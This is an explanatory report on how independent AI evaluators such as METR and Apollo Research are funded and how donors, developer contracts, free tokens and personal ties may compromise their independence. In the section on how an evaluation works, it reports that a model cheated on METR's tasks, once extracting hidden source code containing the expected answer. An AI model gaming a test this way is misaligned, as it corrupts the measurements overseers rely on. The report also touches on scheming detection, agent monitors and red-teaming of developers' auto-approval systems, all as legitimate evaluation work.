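# Philanthropic funding of independent AI evaluators

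## What outside evaluators do and who can pay them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. An evaluator is an outside organisation that runs its own tests or reviews a developer's safety practices. Two of the best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deception by models. Both started on donations, and both are small. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. They guessed that a few hundred people, including government testers, did such work full time.

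The reason for using outside evaluators is that developers' own safety testers have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or personal tie that could bias their judgment or lead a reasonable outsider to trust it less. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a central difficulty whenever a company assesses its own models. Brundage and colleagues describe how release dates put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. An outside evaluator is supposed to be free of that pressure, but whether it is depends partly on who pays it.

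### How an evaluation works

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims.

METR then gave the model a series of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding the affected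 attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, relying on the general trend in AI progress and other test scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up before METR could post it.

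The developer may also cite the work in its system card, the document it publishes with a model to report the model's capabilities, risks and test results. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI said it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, the research group where METR began as a project. It also said that the group could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and never saw the final version. Other cards can be less candid, since the developer writes the card and decides how much to disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, without naming them.

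The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, lists three uses for outside assessors: they can confirm the developer's own tests, try to answer the same safety question with their own methods, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. It names METR and Apollo Research as examples of assessors who bring their own methods. Such assessors have the most freedom, because they choose what to ask. An outside biologist who helps a developer design an internal test is closer to a consultant, and independence matters less in that role.

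### Evaluation and auditing

Journalists and politicians often call evaluators auditors, but the difference matters for funding. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or analysing some property of a model or the company behind it, and verification as checking whether a particular claim is true. An audit involves both. The auditor systematically examines the company's records, technology and claims, with deep access to non-public information, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

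In a clarification published by May 2024, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations and gave three reasons. Non-disclosure agreements covered everything, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release the models. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

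In October 2025, Anthropic showed METR both the full and the redacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage (redaction is the removal of non-public information at the developer's request). METR published its verdict in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but three METR staff members co-wrote their paper, which also states that frontier AI auditing in its full sense does not yet exist. METR has stayed more cautious. In a footnote to its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, it warned readers not to take the work as "robust formal oversight", since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information.

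A research collaborator can depend heavily on the company it studies and still be useful, provided it discloses that dependence. An auditor is useful only if it will report bad news its client does not want to hear. As governments and developers come to rely on evaluators as a check, the auditor's standard becomes the right one for evaluators, whatever they call themselves.

### Who can pay

Four kinds of payer are available: donors, developers, governments and other customers. Each can put pressure on an evaluator in its own way.

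The main attraction of donors' money is that donors buy no service from evaluators and have no contract to renew. However, they can stop giving, and they can choose which lines of research to support. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the donor Cari Tuna said that governments must justify themselves to voters and businesses to shareholders, while philanthropy faces fewer such constraints and can therefore take risks. That freedom also means that few people can hold a donor to account. According to a proposal in Tech Policy Press, donations have filled a gap in funding for independent assessments but are too unpredictable and too small to support a large field.

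When a developer pays, it chooses the evaluator and can choose another next time. Apollo Research accepts this arrangement but tries to limit the damage. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks those who commission its work to pay a fair market price and rules out any fee that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues regard that refusal as necessary but insufficient, because an evaluator may still suspect that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. They compare the risk with the "rubber stamping" that they say financial auditors fell into before the 2008 crisis. Not all developers defend the arrangement. Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said at the same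 time that pooled or government money would be better. Pooled money comes from a fund that several developers pay into and none of them controls.

Developers can also support evaluators in kind. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has listed this free access among the conflicting incentives that remain even though METR refuses payment for evaluations.

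Governments can hire evaluators or support them with grants. METR has had support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A government can cancel such a contract for political reasons or steer the work towards its own concerns. Brundage and colleagues note that national testing bodies often specialise in risks that match national priorities. They would rather have governments set the rules for private auditors than do most of the auditing themselves, partly because public agencies struggle to keep enough specialists and partly to avoid giving one institution so much power over AI.

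The other customers are insurers, and businesses that use AI in risky settings and want to know what they are buying. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it has reason to want accurate results rather than flattering ones. But Brundage and colleagues, two of whom worked for an AI underwriting company, concede that there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. They recommend no particular model of payment. Insurers would presumably also press for tests of the losses they cover, and some of the harms that worry evaluators most are too large for any insurer to cover.

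### The main donors

Three sources of donor money come up repeatedly in the history of evaluators.

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it. Good Ventures has no staff, and the couple work instead through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Tuna chairs and that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS that it began as a joint project with GiveWell, a group that researches which charities do the most good for the money, and that it started funding AI safety in 2015. It now pays for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, among many other things. Good Ventures remains its largest donor, although Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Critics object that the foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Bass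 (2026) alleged on social media that these shares were worth more than $7.7 billion.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for donors to make. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a 2025 grant of $548,000 from him to METR, most of it as a matching pledge.

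Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds that pool contributions from several of them. METR lists it among its many supporters, which also include foundations with no particular tie to AI safety, such as the Packard Foundation.

Effective altruism, a movement that directs giving and careers by estimated impact, connects these three. Its adherents tend to ask how large a problem is, how few people are working on it and how easily money could help. Tuna describes Coefficient Giving's search for causes in almost the same terms. In the 2010s this reasoning led a number of donors to focus on the risk that advanced AI could escape human control, when few other funders took it seriously. That is why so many safety organisations have the same early backers. Not every employee or later donor is an effective altruist, though critics sometimes write as if they all were.

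### Four kinds of dependence

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on them, or on people close to them, in other ways.

An organisation is financially dependent on a payer if losing that payer would seriously harm it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests for models, relies primarily on donors and lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Whether Epoch is dependent on Coefficient Giving is determined by whether it could replace the money if the donor left, not by the size of the grant alone.

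Access dependence is an evaluator's reliance on a developer's permission to see models, staff or documents. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had happened. The developer also controls future access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften a finding to stay on good terms. Philanthropic funding does not remove this pressure, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the evaluators' own written standard has no remedy for it.

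Personal ties between evaluators and AI developers are friendships, relationships, shared workplaces and past or hoped-for jobs. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. But the pool of people who can test frontier models is tiny, and excluding everyone with a friend or former colleague at a developer might leave very few evaluators.

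A shared outlook between funder and evaluator is the hardest influence to identify, because it can work without anyone applying pressure. METR describes its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, and Coefficient Giving's donors worry about much the same thing. People who agree on which dangers matter will tend to fund and run the same tests, and they may overlook other dangers, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It is less clear how this outlook would bias a verdict on a developer. A donor who fears that AI will end in catastrophe may be readier to believe a damning report, but the same donor may also own shares in the company and so have a reason to hope for a clean one.

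### Actual and perceived independence

An evaluator is independent in fact if its ties do not change what it tests, finds or publishes. It is perceived as independent if outsiders have good reason to believe this. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which tests perceived independence, staff should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would "have materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies this test to METR and its peers. He asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of AI developers, and whether a nonprofit in the middle would reassure anyone if the same billionaires invested in the companies and funded the charities that set up "independent" inspectors. The comparison is effective as an argument about appearances, but it is weaker evidence of actual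 bias, because an oil investor's charity has no obvious reason to want stricter controls on oil, while many AI safety donors do want stricter controls on AI.

Actual independence matters because a biased evaluation can help get a dangerous model deployed. Evaluators also need to be seen as independent, because they cannot stop a release and can influence one only if developers, governments and the public believe their reports. Readers often cannot check the work themselves. METR states that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did not change its conclusions or tone. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but readers outside both organisations cannot verify it. The more evidence a developer redacts, the more readers must rely on the evaluator's reputation.

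## METR: from a grant-funded project to many donors

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started METR in 2022, according to the Wikipedia article *METR*. It was then called ARC Evals and was a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Barnes left OpenAI with shares in the company but later wrote that she had sold all of them to limit any "real or perceived" conflict of interest with METR's work.

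### Early grants to ARC

METR began as a team inside a larger charity, ARC, and had no accounts of its own, so its early funding history is mostly ARC's. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave ARC $1,515,000 in 2022 through two grants, which Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists as $265,000 and $1,250,000. The larger grant dates from November 2022 and covered two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, which also mentions earlier support in March.

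Both grants were for general support, so ARC could spend the money on any part of its work. Open Philanthropy explained the smaller grant by describing ARC as developing alignment strategies that industry could adopt immediately and extend to later systems. It gave nearly the same explanation for the larger grant, and neither explanation mentions tests of existing models. Open Philanthropy seems to have been backing ARC's alignment research, but ARC may well have spent some of the money on Barnes's team.

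### The first accounts

In December 2023 the team was leaving ARC to become a separate charity called METR. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of the charity's US tax filing, lists income of $13,639,155 and spending of $8,234,524 for 2024. Donations made up 99.7% of the income, and the remaining $36,120 came from investments. METR reported no income from services, the category where evaluation fees would normally appear. This supports its statement that developers do not pay it, at least for 2024.

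METR finished 2024 with net assets of $5,404,631. Its income for 2024 exceeded its spending by the same amount, so the new charity must have started the year with no net assets. At the 2024 rate of spending, the year-end reserve would have lasted about eight months.

Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database for grantmakers, lists three organisations that gave METR grants in 2024: ARC itself; Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth; and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for many donors. The largest grant was a little over $4.5 million and the median was about $184,000, so the three together cannot have come to much more than $4.9 million. Roughly $8.7 million of METR's income therefore came from other donors.

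The database does not show which donor gave which amount. ARC is the most likely source of the $4.5 million, since a new charity with no assets and a payroll to meet would need a transfer from its parent, but this is a guess. According to Impala, no single source supplied half or more of METR's income. A gift worth a third of the year's income would still make METR seriously dependent on the donor if METR had to win it again every year, but it would matter much less if it was a one-time transfer from ARC when the two separated.

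### The Audacious Project

METR's largest known award came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of donors hosted by the conference organisation TED. METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that the group had raised about $38 million for Canary, its joint project with RAND, an American policy research institute. About $17 million of this was for METR. That is roughly twice what METR spent in 2024 and more than its whole income that year, so some of it must count towards its income in later years.

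Within Canary, METR works on what AI systems can do as autonomous agents, while RAND mainly assesses how people could misuse them. The Audacious Project's *Canary* begins its description of the problem with bad actors who exploit AI. A donor can take that danger seriously without having a view on METR's main worry, that AI systems might one day escape human control.

The group's members include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott, the Emerson Collective and the Skoll Foundation. The other projects it chose in 2024 included an Argentine team of forensic anthropologists and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation. The donors have wide interests, and it would be hard to call them a faction within AI safety. But METR's announcement lists members of the group without identifying which of them paid for Canary, so the list is better evidence of the group's general character than of who funded METR.

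METR calls the award its first funding on an institutional scale. When Barnes appealed for donations on an effective altruism forum in 2025, one reader congratulated METR on the award and took it as a sign that METR could raise money outside the movement. The reader considered such money especially valuable because it would otherwise have gone to causes that effective altruists think less worthwhile, and tentatively concluded that individual effective altruists should probably give elsewhere. This reasoning also matters for METR's independence, because some of its original supporters may decide that it no longer needs them as it attracts outside donors.

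### Current donors

METR's website now lists supporters well beyond the usual funders of AI safety. They include people from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set up with his wife Wendy. Dylan Field, who co-founded the design software company Figma, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, are also listed. The list also includes funders with closer ties to effective altruism: Longview Philanthropy, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The UK AI Security Institute is the only government body listed.

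The list gives neither amounts nor dates. METR treats its funding, its relationships with developers and its access to unreleased models as potentially confidential. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels for such information, from public to "internally siloed". Donors may have good reasons for wanting privacy, but readers cannot tell from the names alone whether METR relies on all fifteen donors about equally or depends on just two of them. One public amount, Jaan Tallinn's 2025 grant of $548,000, equals about 4% of METR's 2024 income.

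In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, METR told potential donors that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work: industry-wide risk assessments, measurement of what models can do, and research on automated monitoring of AI behaviour. The total of $15 million would be nearly double what METR spent in 2024.

### Whether Open Philanthropy funded METR

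Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, does not appear ever to have funded METR directly. Its known grants went to ARC in 2022 and to RAND in 2025. METR's list of supporters doesn't include it under either name, nor does it include Good Ventures, the foundation behind it. The list ends with "many others", so it is incomplete, but it would be odd for METR to thank much smaller donors by name and leave out the best-known funder in its field, especially one that publishes its grants.

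The Silicon Valley Community Foundation passes on gifts on behalf of the people whose accounts it manages, so its name on a grant does not show who decided to make it. This gap is a reason for some caution about METR's 2024 income, but it is not evidence of a hidden grant.

Some of Open Philanthropy's money probably reached METR's work through ARC. It may have paid the team's salaries before the split, and any remainder could have been part of ARC's grant to the new charity. Even if ARC had saved the entire $1,515,000 and given it to METR in 2024, Open Philanthropy's share of METR's income that year would have been only 11%.

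Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but writes that METR's most recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving. He suspects RAND received the money on the unspoken understanding that it would go to METR, though he admits he cannot prove this.

The grant record suggests otherwise. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years "in support of its work on Canary", according to the grant text, dated September 2025, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. Here "its" most naturally means RAND's. METR does not name RAND among its supporters, and the grant came almost a year after the Audacious award, which already covered METR's part of the project. RAND's *Canary* credits the Audacious Project with the joint funding and adds that RAND's own research funds and other partners support related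 work, so RAND had been looking for money beyond the original award. A weaker version of the complaint still holds, because METR benefits when its partner in a shared project is well funded, and Open Philanthropy is now one of that partner's funders.

Personal ties have linked METR and Open Philanthropy more closely than funding has. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was an unpaid adviser to METR. In *Holden Karnofsky*, METR now describes him as a former adviser with no remaining affiliation. It also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. An unpaid adviser who offers no grant can still influence an organisation's priorities, and a donor list would not show that influence.

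### Why METR refuses developers' money

In her 2025 appeal, Barnes wrote that METR had not accepted payment from developers for running evaluations. METR states more broadly on its website that it has not accepted any funding from AI companies. Both statements are worded as descriptions of what METR has done so far, not as promises.

METR's main reason is that people need to be able to trust its conclusions. According to Barnes, part of its job is to assess developers' arguments that their models are safe, and these arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how a developer trained a model and built its safeguards. Outsiders who cannot check these details would have more reason to doubt METR's judgement if the developer were paying for it.

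Donations also let METR choose its own research topics. METR tells prospective donors that independent funding has been crucial for pursuing its most promising research. One result it lists is a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to commission this study. METR later began a larger version with around 40 programmers, up from 16.

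The industry-wide risk assessments are another example. They combine findings about several developers into one public report, so no single company is the obvious customer. A developer might pay for a report on its own model but see no reason to pay for one that compares it with its rivals.

### The cost of refusing

Because of this policy, METR must use donated money to pay people whom AI developers also want to hire. Barnes described growing the research team as the main constraint on METR's work, and wrote that fundraising limited recruitment, especially given "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

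According to its tax filing, METR's highest salary in 2024 was $243,560, for a member of its technical staff. Barnes received $172,737 from METR and another $75,637 from related organisations. Salaries took up about half of METR's spending. These are high salaries for a charity, but METR can't also offer shares, which could make a developer's employees rich if the company does well.

METR can still attract such people. In 2025 it hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI, where he was a data scientist. But offering lower pay than developers do affects who applies. People who believe that AI could be catastrophic have a stronger reason to accept less money than people who merely find the work interesting. METR's policy of not taking developers' money may therefore make its staff more uniform in outlook. Matching developers' pay would reduce this effect but would require much larger donations,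 and probably larger donors.

One of Gyges's objections to METR as a check on Anthropic is its size. He cites a figure of about 35 employees, of whom he thinks only a small fraction work directly on evaluations, compared with thousands at Anthropic. He presents this separately from his complaints about METR's finances, but the two are connected because the funders best able to pay for a much larger METR are AI developers, whose money he would least like it to take.

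### Gifts from developers' employees

METR used to accept some money from people who worked for developers. In 2025 Barnes wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, subject to constraints such as taking nothing from senior decision-makers and keeping employees' gifts below half of its funding. She listed this policy among METR's conflicting incentives.

METR now states on its donation page that it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" matters because wealthy people often give through a fund that makes the payment for them, and an employee could otherwise donate through such a fund without breaking the rule.

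METR published the new rule on its website without a date or a reason. The rule came after Barnes's appeal, so the change dates from 2025 or 2026. In the same period METR moved from testing individual models to judging whole companies, and in October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR has not linked the rule change to its larger role, though it would be natural to tighten its rules as that role grew.

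The old limits were in any case weak. An evaluator could have received 49% of its income from one developer's staff without breaching the ceiling, and it would have been in serious trouble if they stopped giving. Barring senior decision-makers addressed the fear that someone in charge might use a gift as leverage, but many ordinary employees hold shares in their company. They stand to lose money if METR publishes a damaging report, and how much they can give depends on how well the company does.

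As worded, the current rule covers employees but still leaves out former employees, investors and others who hold shares in a developer. It may also be hard to enforce, because METR recommends that most donors give through every.org, a platform that passes on their gifts in batches. METR may therefore depend partly on donors not to give if the rule excludes them.

The rule also costs METR donations. Employees of developers understand METR's work better than almost anyone, many of them worry about the same risks, and the rise in their companies' value has made some of them very rich. METR gave up these willing donors while asking for nearly twice its 2024 budget, which makes the refusal a more credible sign of its priorities.

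### Free tokens

METR does accept free use of developers' models. Companies measure and sell this use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Gyges argues that tokens are equivalent to cash because they are the main product these companies sell. He is sure that METR would never resell its tokens, but reckons that it could make many millions of dollars if it did. In his view, it may be ethically reasonable to refuse cash and accept tokens, but an organisation that does so cannot call itself independent.

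METR has responded by disclosing the tokens, without denying that they matter. In her appeal, Barnes acknowledged that several developers continued to provide free access even when METR was not evaluating a particular model.

The strength of the objection depends on how METR uses the free tokens, and it is weak when they are used for evaluations. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, often before release, when the model is not yet on sale. The test uses up the tokens, and nobody at METR profits from them. Charging for them would make outside scrutiny more expensive and do little for independence.

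The objection is strong for engineering. When METR's staff use a developer's model to write METR's own software, free tokens save METR money it would otherwise spend from donations. A business that got its software tools free from a supplier would call this a subsidy. Research is a mixed case. A study of how well one model can monitor another needs access to both, but a researcher who uses a model to tidy up data could buy the service.

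The value of the tokens matters too, but neither METR nor Gyges gives a figure. If they were worth $4 million a year at list prices, or about half of METR's 2024 spending, METR would struggle to replace them, whereas a single donor could cover the loss if they were worth $200,000. METR receives tokens from more than one developer, so if one cut it off, it could use another company's models for everyday work, but not when the task was to evaluate the model it had lost.

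Anthropic has published its own test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part by refusing cash, unless the free tokens it receives are worth a great deal. The operational part is harder to meet because METR builds its tools with free help from the models it tests. METR could settle most of the doubt by paying the ordinary price for the tokens it uses in engineering and general research, and by publishing the value of the remaining free tokens from each developer. It would have to ask its donors for the extra money.

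## Apollo Research: from grants to investors

Apollo Research's early funding came from some of the donors who also support METR's field. Unlike METR, it charges developers for its work, and it has also had investors since January 2026. Apollo began in London in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers who wanted to detect models that appear to share their developers' goals while hiding different ones, a behavior Apollo now calls "scheming".

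### Starting under a fiscal sponsor

A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes in a new project so the project can receive tax-deductible gifts before it has its own charitable status. Apollo's sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity with roots in effective altruism. Donors gave to Rethink Priorities and marked their gifts for Apollo, which told them the sponsor would pass on the full amount. According to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, the charity also recruited staff and handled visa applications for its sponsored projects, which in 2023 included Epoch AI.

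Sponsorship let Apollo start quickly, but it makes Apollo's early finances hard to follow. A sponsored project's income goes into the sponsor's accounts, so there is no tax filing comparable to METR's for Apollo's first years.

Apollo's largest known donor was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* records another of $2,178,700 in May 2024. The purpose of these grants is clearer than that of the early grants to ARC, because Open Philanthropy described Apollo from the start as an organisation that would research how to evaluate whether models are safe.

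Apollo described its early funding more fully when it asked for more money on Manifund, a website where donors discuss and fund projects in public. *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* lists about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from everyone else. Apollo was therefore financially dependent on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied roughly two-thirds of the total. The total was enough to pay the existing team for about a year.

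The Manifund appeal raised another $300,000 from Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, who both worked at Anthropic. They were Manifund "regrantors", people the site gives a budget to distribute as they see fit. Hubinger also disclosed that he had mentored Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive. METR's current rule against donations made at the direction of developers' employees would probably have excluded this money. It was a small part of Apollo's funding, but it shows how few people outside the developers an AI safety organisation could ask for money in 2023.

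### Paid work for developers

In its 2023 announcement, Apollo Research wrote that donors or public bodies would ideally fund all of its work, and that maximising profit from audits would create "obvious perverse incentives". It left open whether it would become a company, which would depend on how much donors gave and whether it could find a product that both made money and improved safety. By the time of the Manifund appeal later that year, Apollo planned to become a public benefit corporation within twelve months. Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund donor, supported the project but wrote that he would prefer a nonprofit to a company selling audits.

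The change took longer than planned, but Apollo began paid work while it was still a nonprofit project. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reported income from commercial contracts with governments and frontier AI companies, as well as gifts from many foundations and individuals. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. It was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft.

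Apollo has not published the share of its income that came from developers. Its donation page from the years under Rethink Priorities stated that it relied "primarily" on philanthropy, so contracts of all kinds presumably brought in less than half. The developers' share could therefore have been anywhere from very small to nearly half. An evaluator could afford to lose a client if developers supplied 5% of its income, but not if they supplied 40% and most of that came from OpenAI.

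By late 2025, Apollo Research had written rules for this work. They set conditions on the fees developers pay for evaluations and bar Apollo from accepting separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

Apollo continued to struggle to raise donations. As of the end of 2024, it typically had enough money for nine months and was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year. Its leaders complained that fundraising took them away from technical work and management. They also wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries". In 2023 they had estimated that the big developers paid two to ten times as much as Apollo.

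### The change of January 2026

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving Rethink Priorities and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh profit alongside a public purpose named in its charter.

The new company first needed the right to use the nonprofit's research. Donations had paid for much of that work, and a charity cannot give valuable assets to a business for the benefit of its owners. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company then bought it from the nonprofit at that value. Apollo's announcement did not include the price or the name of the firm. The purchase protects donors against the most obvious abuse, but their money had also helped build an experienced team, a reputation and working relationships with every major developer. The company gained these too, and a valuation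 of intellectual property would not normally capture all of their value.

The nonprofit kept the proceeds. Apollo had not settled the nonprofit's future but intended to spend the remaining money on its original mission, for example by supporting other work on evaluations. Apollo also said it had told foundations for years that it might become a company. The documents from 2023 support this, so donors have little reason to complain that Apollo misled them, although some may regret the result.

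The company then raised a seed round, usually a start-up's first substantial sale of shares. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round, and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo reported that investors had offered more than it wanted to take. No frontier developer invested, in keeping with Apollo's rules, but those rules do not cover investors who also own shares in a developer.

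Apollo raised this money to build products. Donors still pay for part of its governance work, such as advice to governments, and for some of its research. Donor funding suits the governance work in particular, because few customers would pay for it and a government would be right to distrust advice on regulating developers if developers had funded it.

### Apollo's case for becoming a company

Apollo gave two main reasons for the change. Developers and others wanted more of its research and evaluations, and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It also argued that safety tools were far behind what increasingly capable AI systems required, and that catching up would take a much larger organisation.

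In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn argued more broadly that feedback from customers is now at least as useful as traditional research in some areas of AI safety. He compared the field with solar power, where progress first depended on scientific discoveries, which suited universities, and later on mass production, which suited companies. He regarded incentives as the crux, because the argument works only if what customers will pay for also reduces the most serious risks.

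The argument from scale is the stronger of the two. Apollo had already been charging for its services as a nonprofit, so demand alone did not require a new legal form. But a nonprofit cannot sell shares to investors or offer them to staff, and Apollo had struggled to raise money and offer competitive pay. Although its announcement did not blame donors for the change, the founders had said in 2023 that the choice would depend partly on how much donors gave, and at the end of 2024 they were still asking for reliable long-term support.

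Depending on who the customers are, a successful product could even make Apollo more independent. With hundreds of business customers, the company could withstand losing OpenAI as a client and would no longer need Coefficient Giving to survive.

### Selling products and evaluating customers

Apollo launched its product, Watcher, in February 2026 (Apollo Research, 2026), together with Tailscale, a networking software company. Watcher monitors coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, it compares each action with the user's request, blocks risky actions before they run and keeps a record for the customer's security team. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* reports that by December 2026 Watcher was processing trillions of tokens a month for fast-growing companies that build agents and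 for multinational businesses.

None of these descriptions identifies a frontier developer as a customer. But Apollo's January announcement gave priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which OpenAI and Anthropic are. If one of them bought Watcher, Apollo could lose two contracts instead of one over a harsh evaluation. Apollo's published rules would not prevent this, because they restrict grants and investments but not product sales. The problem extends beyond start-ups, since Accenture also has commercial ties to Anthropic, whose models it has agreed to evaluate.

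Apollo already has another kind of conflict of interest, because developers make monitoring products too. In July 2026 it described a pilot in which it attacked Anthropic's "auto mode" to find weaknesses. Auto mode decides whether a coding agent may take its next action. In October Apollo published lessons from a similar exercise with OpenAI's Codex auto-review. Both systems do much the same job as Apollo's own product, Watcher. Building Watcher probably makes Apollo's staff better at finding flaws in such systems, but it also gives them a commercial reason to judge the developers' systems inadequate.

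More generally, Apollo can sell more monitoring through Watcher if companies believe that AI agents are likely to deceive them, so it has a reason to be alarming. An evaluator paid by a developer also has a reason to be lenient. These incentives need not cancel out, because a report could be too gentle about a client's model and too gloomy about agents in general. Readers would have trouble telling either bias from an honest judgement.

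Apollo has a separate product team, which its head of research, Alexander Meinke, does not run. This should reduce day-to-day pressure on researchers, but the chief executive, Hobbhahn, is responsible for both product and evaluations. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists him under monitoring and product.

Investors add a slower kind of pressure. Venture capital firms expect most of their investments to do poorly and rely on a few to grow enormously. Evaluating models for a handful of developers is unlikely to produce that growth, but selling software to thousands of businesses might. Even if nobody asked Apollo to soften a report, its best engineers and most of its management's attention could move to Watcher. The evaluations would then still be honest but less thorough than they might have been.

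### What the mission directors can prevent

Apollo's main safeguard against such pressure is two "mission seats" on its board, the third and the sixth. The directors who hold them must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission first. The board had only three seats at the time of the announcement, so it had one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*.

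Kokotajlo can object if the company considers, for example, selling itself to a developer, and he can vote against the sale without having to show that this makes shareholders richer. If the other two directors disagree, his vote decides. He could also resign and explain why. That threat matters more at an evaluator than at most companies, because an evaluator's reports are of little use once people stop trusting it.

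But the other two directors can outvote him, and four ordinary directors could outvote two mission directors on a board of six. Apollo announced no veto for the mission seats, though it said it was working on further safeguards. The board is also too far from daily work to notice if a researcher drops an awkward test or words a finding too kindly.

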